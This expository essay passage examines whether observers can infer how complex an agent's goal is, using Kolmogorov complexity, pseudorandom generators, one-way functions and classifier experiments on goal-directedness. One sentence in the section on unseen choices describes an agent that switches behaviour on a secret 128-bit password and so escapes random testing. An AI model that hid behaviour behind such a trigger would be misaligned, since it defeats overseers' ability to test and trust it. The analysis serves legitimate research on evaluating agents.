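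In practice, people often use a file's size after compression with a good program as an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Vitányi defends this for natural data, which he assumes contain no hidden mathematical structure like the digits of π. He is more critical of estimates based on the output of small Turing machines, which Zenil and colleagues used for the ants' paths. The theorem behind that method has an unknown constant that is probably far more than 100 bits, while the complexities being estimated are likely below 20 bits. The resulting scores may still correlate with how long ants spend in contact, but such a correlation wouldn't show that they measure K.

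### A million yes-or-no choices

Even an observer who needs only good evidence can fail to tell a simple goal from a complex one. Suppose two agents each answer yes or no to the same million questions. One gets its answers from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a long stream of bits. The other reads its answers from a table filled in by coin tosses. Describing the generator and its seed takes a few thousand bits, and so does describing the goal "give the answer in the stream". Describing the table takes about a million bits, and by the two-sided bound, so does describing any goal that explains it.

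In principle, the record contains enough information to tell the agents apart. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so the generator could have produced at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of 200 answers. The chance that a table filled by coin tosses begins with one of those patterns is at most 2⁻⁷². An observer with unlimited time could therefore try every seed and be practically certain which agent gave the 200 answers. But a computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

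For well-tested pseudorandom generators, nobody knows a practical method that tells the two agents apart much better than guessing. Both agents say yes about half the time, compression programs can't shorten either record, and a neural network trained on the first 900,000 answers would predict the rest no better than chance. Choosing the questions doesn't help either if the agent uses a pseudorandom function, a related tool that gives a random-looking answer to any question, in any order.

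These tools exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on such functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The assumption that they exist is about what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular generator is secure with a 128-bit seed, and confidence that one is comes from years of failed attacks.

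*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) studies Kᵗ, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a set number of steps. Unlike K, Kᵗ is computable, because the search can stop each program when its time is up. Earlier researchers had noticed that a fast method for computing Kᵗ would break every pseudorandom generator. Random strings almost always have a high Kᵗ, while a generator's output has a low one, so computing Kᵗ would tell them apart.

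Liu and Pass proved that the connection holds in both directions, even for methods that sometimes make mistakes. One-way functions exist exactly when every fast method gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a small share of strings, such as one in a million strings of a million bits. So much of modern cryptography would fail if observers could reliably measure the complexity of behavior in this sense, and secure cryptography is possible if they can't.

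An observer can easily get the complexity of most strings roughly right, though, by always answering "a million bits". That answer is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but about one in a million random records, but it is wrong for every agent that uses a generator. Random strings are a poor model of the agents people meet, because many of those agents run on short programs.

A similar result holds for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), one-way functions exist exactly when some fast process produces strings that no fast method can compress to near their shortest possible length. But this cryptographic limit isn't just a version of Chaitin's theorem. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes finding a time-limited description length, which requires only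 enough computing time, from certifying true randomness, and it offers no theorem that derives one limit from the other.

The agent with the generator is contrived, but agents also use generators for ordinary purposes. A poker program needs to be unpredictable, and many learning algorithms explore by trying random actions. Part of such an agent's behavior looks patternless to an outsider, although anyone who could read the code would find the generator and its seed.

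### Simple goals with mistakes

Richard Ngo has pointed out that a little randomness can make a simple agent look like the maximizer of an extremely complex utility function. If some of an agent's actions are random, any simple utility function will eventually fail to predict one of them. A function that fits exactly has to account for every random action, so it gets longer as the agent keeps acting.

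To see how much longer, take an agent with a 300-bit goal and a 3,000-bit planner that faces a million yes-or-no choices. On 2% of them it tosses a coin instead of following its goal, so it goes against the goal about 10,000 times. Recording which choices those were takes

log₂ (number of ways to pick 10,000 choices out of 1,000,000) ≈ 80,800 bits.

We can treat these exceptions as part of what the agent wants, or as mistakes:

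| Account of the million choices | Goal | Planner | Mistakes | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every choice | none | none | none | 1,000,000 |
| A goal that fits every choice | 81,100 | 3,000 | 0 | 84,100 |
| A simple goal with mistakes | 300 | 3,000 | 80,800 | 84,100 |

If we insist on an exact fit, the agent's goal is 270 times as complex as it is if we allow mistakes. The totals are the same, so description length alone doesn't tell us which account is right, just as it couldn't for the maze robot with 1,000 unexplained detours. But the two accounts make different predictions. If the exceptions are preferences, the agent should make the same unusual choice when it faces the same question again. If they are coin tosses, it should follow its simple goal about 99% of the time. Repeating a few hundred of the unusual questions would settle the matter. (It wouldn't if the agent's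 mistakes are fixed quirks that recur every time.)

Ngo expected people to reply that the agent maximizes a simple function but acts randomly some of the time. Another reply was that the utility function could refer to notes attached to the agent's actions, such as "this action was random", and reward the agent for following its usual procedure. Ngo objected that an agent might also follow moral rules or choose in alphabetical order, so the notes would have to be able to describe every possible decision procedure. He thought it would then be better to study the decision procedures directly.

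An agent needs an enormously complex utility function if its actions are truly random, but not if they come from a short pseudorandom generator. In that case, an exact utility function can include the generator and its seed, and takes only a few thousand bits. An observer who couldn't find the seed would still need the 80,800 bits, so the utility function would appear much more complex than it is.

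Allowing mistakes doesn't always favor the simpler goal. In another agent's record, the 10,000 exceptions might follow a pattern that a more complex, 50,000-bit goal could explain, leaving only 1,000 mistakes. Listing those takes about 11,400 bits, so the total falls from 84,100 bits to 64,400, and the complex goal gives the shorter account.

The length of the record also matters. With 1% mistakes, the simple goal saves about 0.92 bits per choice, so it takes about 3,600 choices to offset the 3,300 bits needed to describe the goal and planner. In a record of 100 choices, a plain list of the choices is shorter, even if the agent never makes a mistake. With a million choices, a goal that predicts only 54% of them correctly still saves more bits than it adds.

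### Choices the observer hasn't seen

A simple goal and a complex one can lead to the same behavior in every situation observed so far and to different behavior in others. More observation rules out some goals, but it gives much stronger evidence that behavior is simple in most situations than that it is simple in all of them.

Suppose an agent can answer any question that is 100 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such questions. An observer picks a million at random and finds that a simple goal predicts every answer. The observer can then be 95% confident that the goal predicts at least 99.9997% of all the answers. But the remaining 0.0003% amounts to nearly 4 × 10²⁴ questions, and the agent's answers to those could follow no pattern. The agent's hardware does limit how complex its policy can be. If its whole program fits in a billion bytes, the complexity of its policy is at most 8 billion bits.

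Finding a difference is much easier when the observer is comparing two specific goals. The observer can compute the best policy for each and look for a situation where they choose different actions. Suppose the observer has seen the maze robot take one route to the exit. The robot might care only about getting out, or it might also dislike certain cells off that route. Starting it in the same place again would not help distinguish these goals. The observer could instead start it near the disliked cells and open a wall to create two equally short ways out, only one of which passes through a disliked cell. A robot that cares only about getting out would be indifferent between them, so even a slight dislike of that cell would decide the robot's choice. The observer would also have to repeat the test with the two routes swapped, in case the robot just has a habit of going left.

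Amin and Singh choose such tests systematically by changing the agent's environment, but they assume the agent is rational. Random testing would also fail on some agents. If an agent follows a simple goal until it sees a particular 128-bit password and then follows a table, an observer who doesn't know the password has practically no chance of finding it by trial and error.

### An early experimental test

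In 2024 Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tested whether a classifier could recognize the kind of reward behind a policy. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they compare three ways of producing policies:

- picking an action at random in every state;
- giving every move a random reward and computing the best policy (dense rewards);
- giving only some of the moves a random reward and computing the best policy (sparse rewards).

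They measure goal-directedness by how much more likely one of these methods is to produce a policy than another. A classifier trained on equal numbers of optimal and random policies can estimate this. If it gives a policy a 75% chance of being optimal, the policy is three times as likely under the reward-based method as under the random one.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 MDPs, each with 10 states and four actions, one of which always let the agent stay where it was. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the rest. A classifier could distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones. The best clue was how often a policy stayed put, which optimal policies did less. The next best was how many other states the agent could reach from the states it visited. This fits Turner and colleagues' theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

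Xu and Rivera's classifier failed to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones. They attribute the failure to its design and the features they gave it, but the setup also made the task very hard. They chose the number of rewarded moves at random from 1 up to the total, so a "sparse" reward still covered about half of the moves on average. Each policy was also just ten choices among four actions, which take only 20 bits to specify. By the two-sided bound, no policy here needs a goal much longer than that, however many random numbers went into the actual reward.

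A larger experiment used Taxi, a simulated driving game with 500 states, in which sparse rewards covered only about 1% of the states. A neural network classified policies it hadn't seen before with low error, but it did badly on policies from other sources. It rated agents trained on the game's own, fairly sparse reward as having dense rewards, however long they had trained. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions so that the agents got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. The ratings seemed to depend on how often a policy stayed in one place, and Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive.

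They then turned to LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained some copies on school mathematics problems with a dense loss, which scores the model's prediction of every token, and others with a sparse loss, which scores only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They trained a classifier on one set of problems and tested it on models trained on another. It correctly rated the one-token models as the sparsest, followed by the ten-token and dense models, and its accuracy with the dense loss was above 70%.

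The classifier in this test used the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and not their behavior. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who saw only the models' answers could tell the models apart. Xu and Rivera also note that the classifier may have learned to recognize side effects of their training method, and that they had not tested it on other types of model.

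A sparse reward is also not necessarily a simple one. In the maze, a reward equal to each cell's column number covers all 10,000 cells but takes one line of code. Putting a reward of 1 in each of 100 scattered cells covers only 1% of the maze but takes about 800 bits to describe. In the language models, both losses reward predicting the next token correctly and differ only in how often the model gets feedback. The classifier may therefore have detected how the models were trained rather than how complex their goals were. Xu and Rivera treat sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity and suggest replacing it with a measure of compressibility.

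The "hot mess" experiments that Anthropic described in 2026 measured whether much larger models fail systematically, but a model could fail systematically because of a simple goal or a complex one. A more direct test would reward the same number of states in every environment and vary only whether the rewards follow a pattern. The environments would have to be large enough for the patternless rewards to affect thousands of choices, and the classifier would have to receive only those choices.
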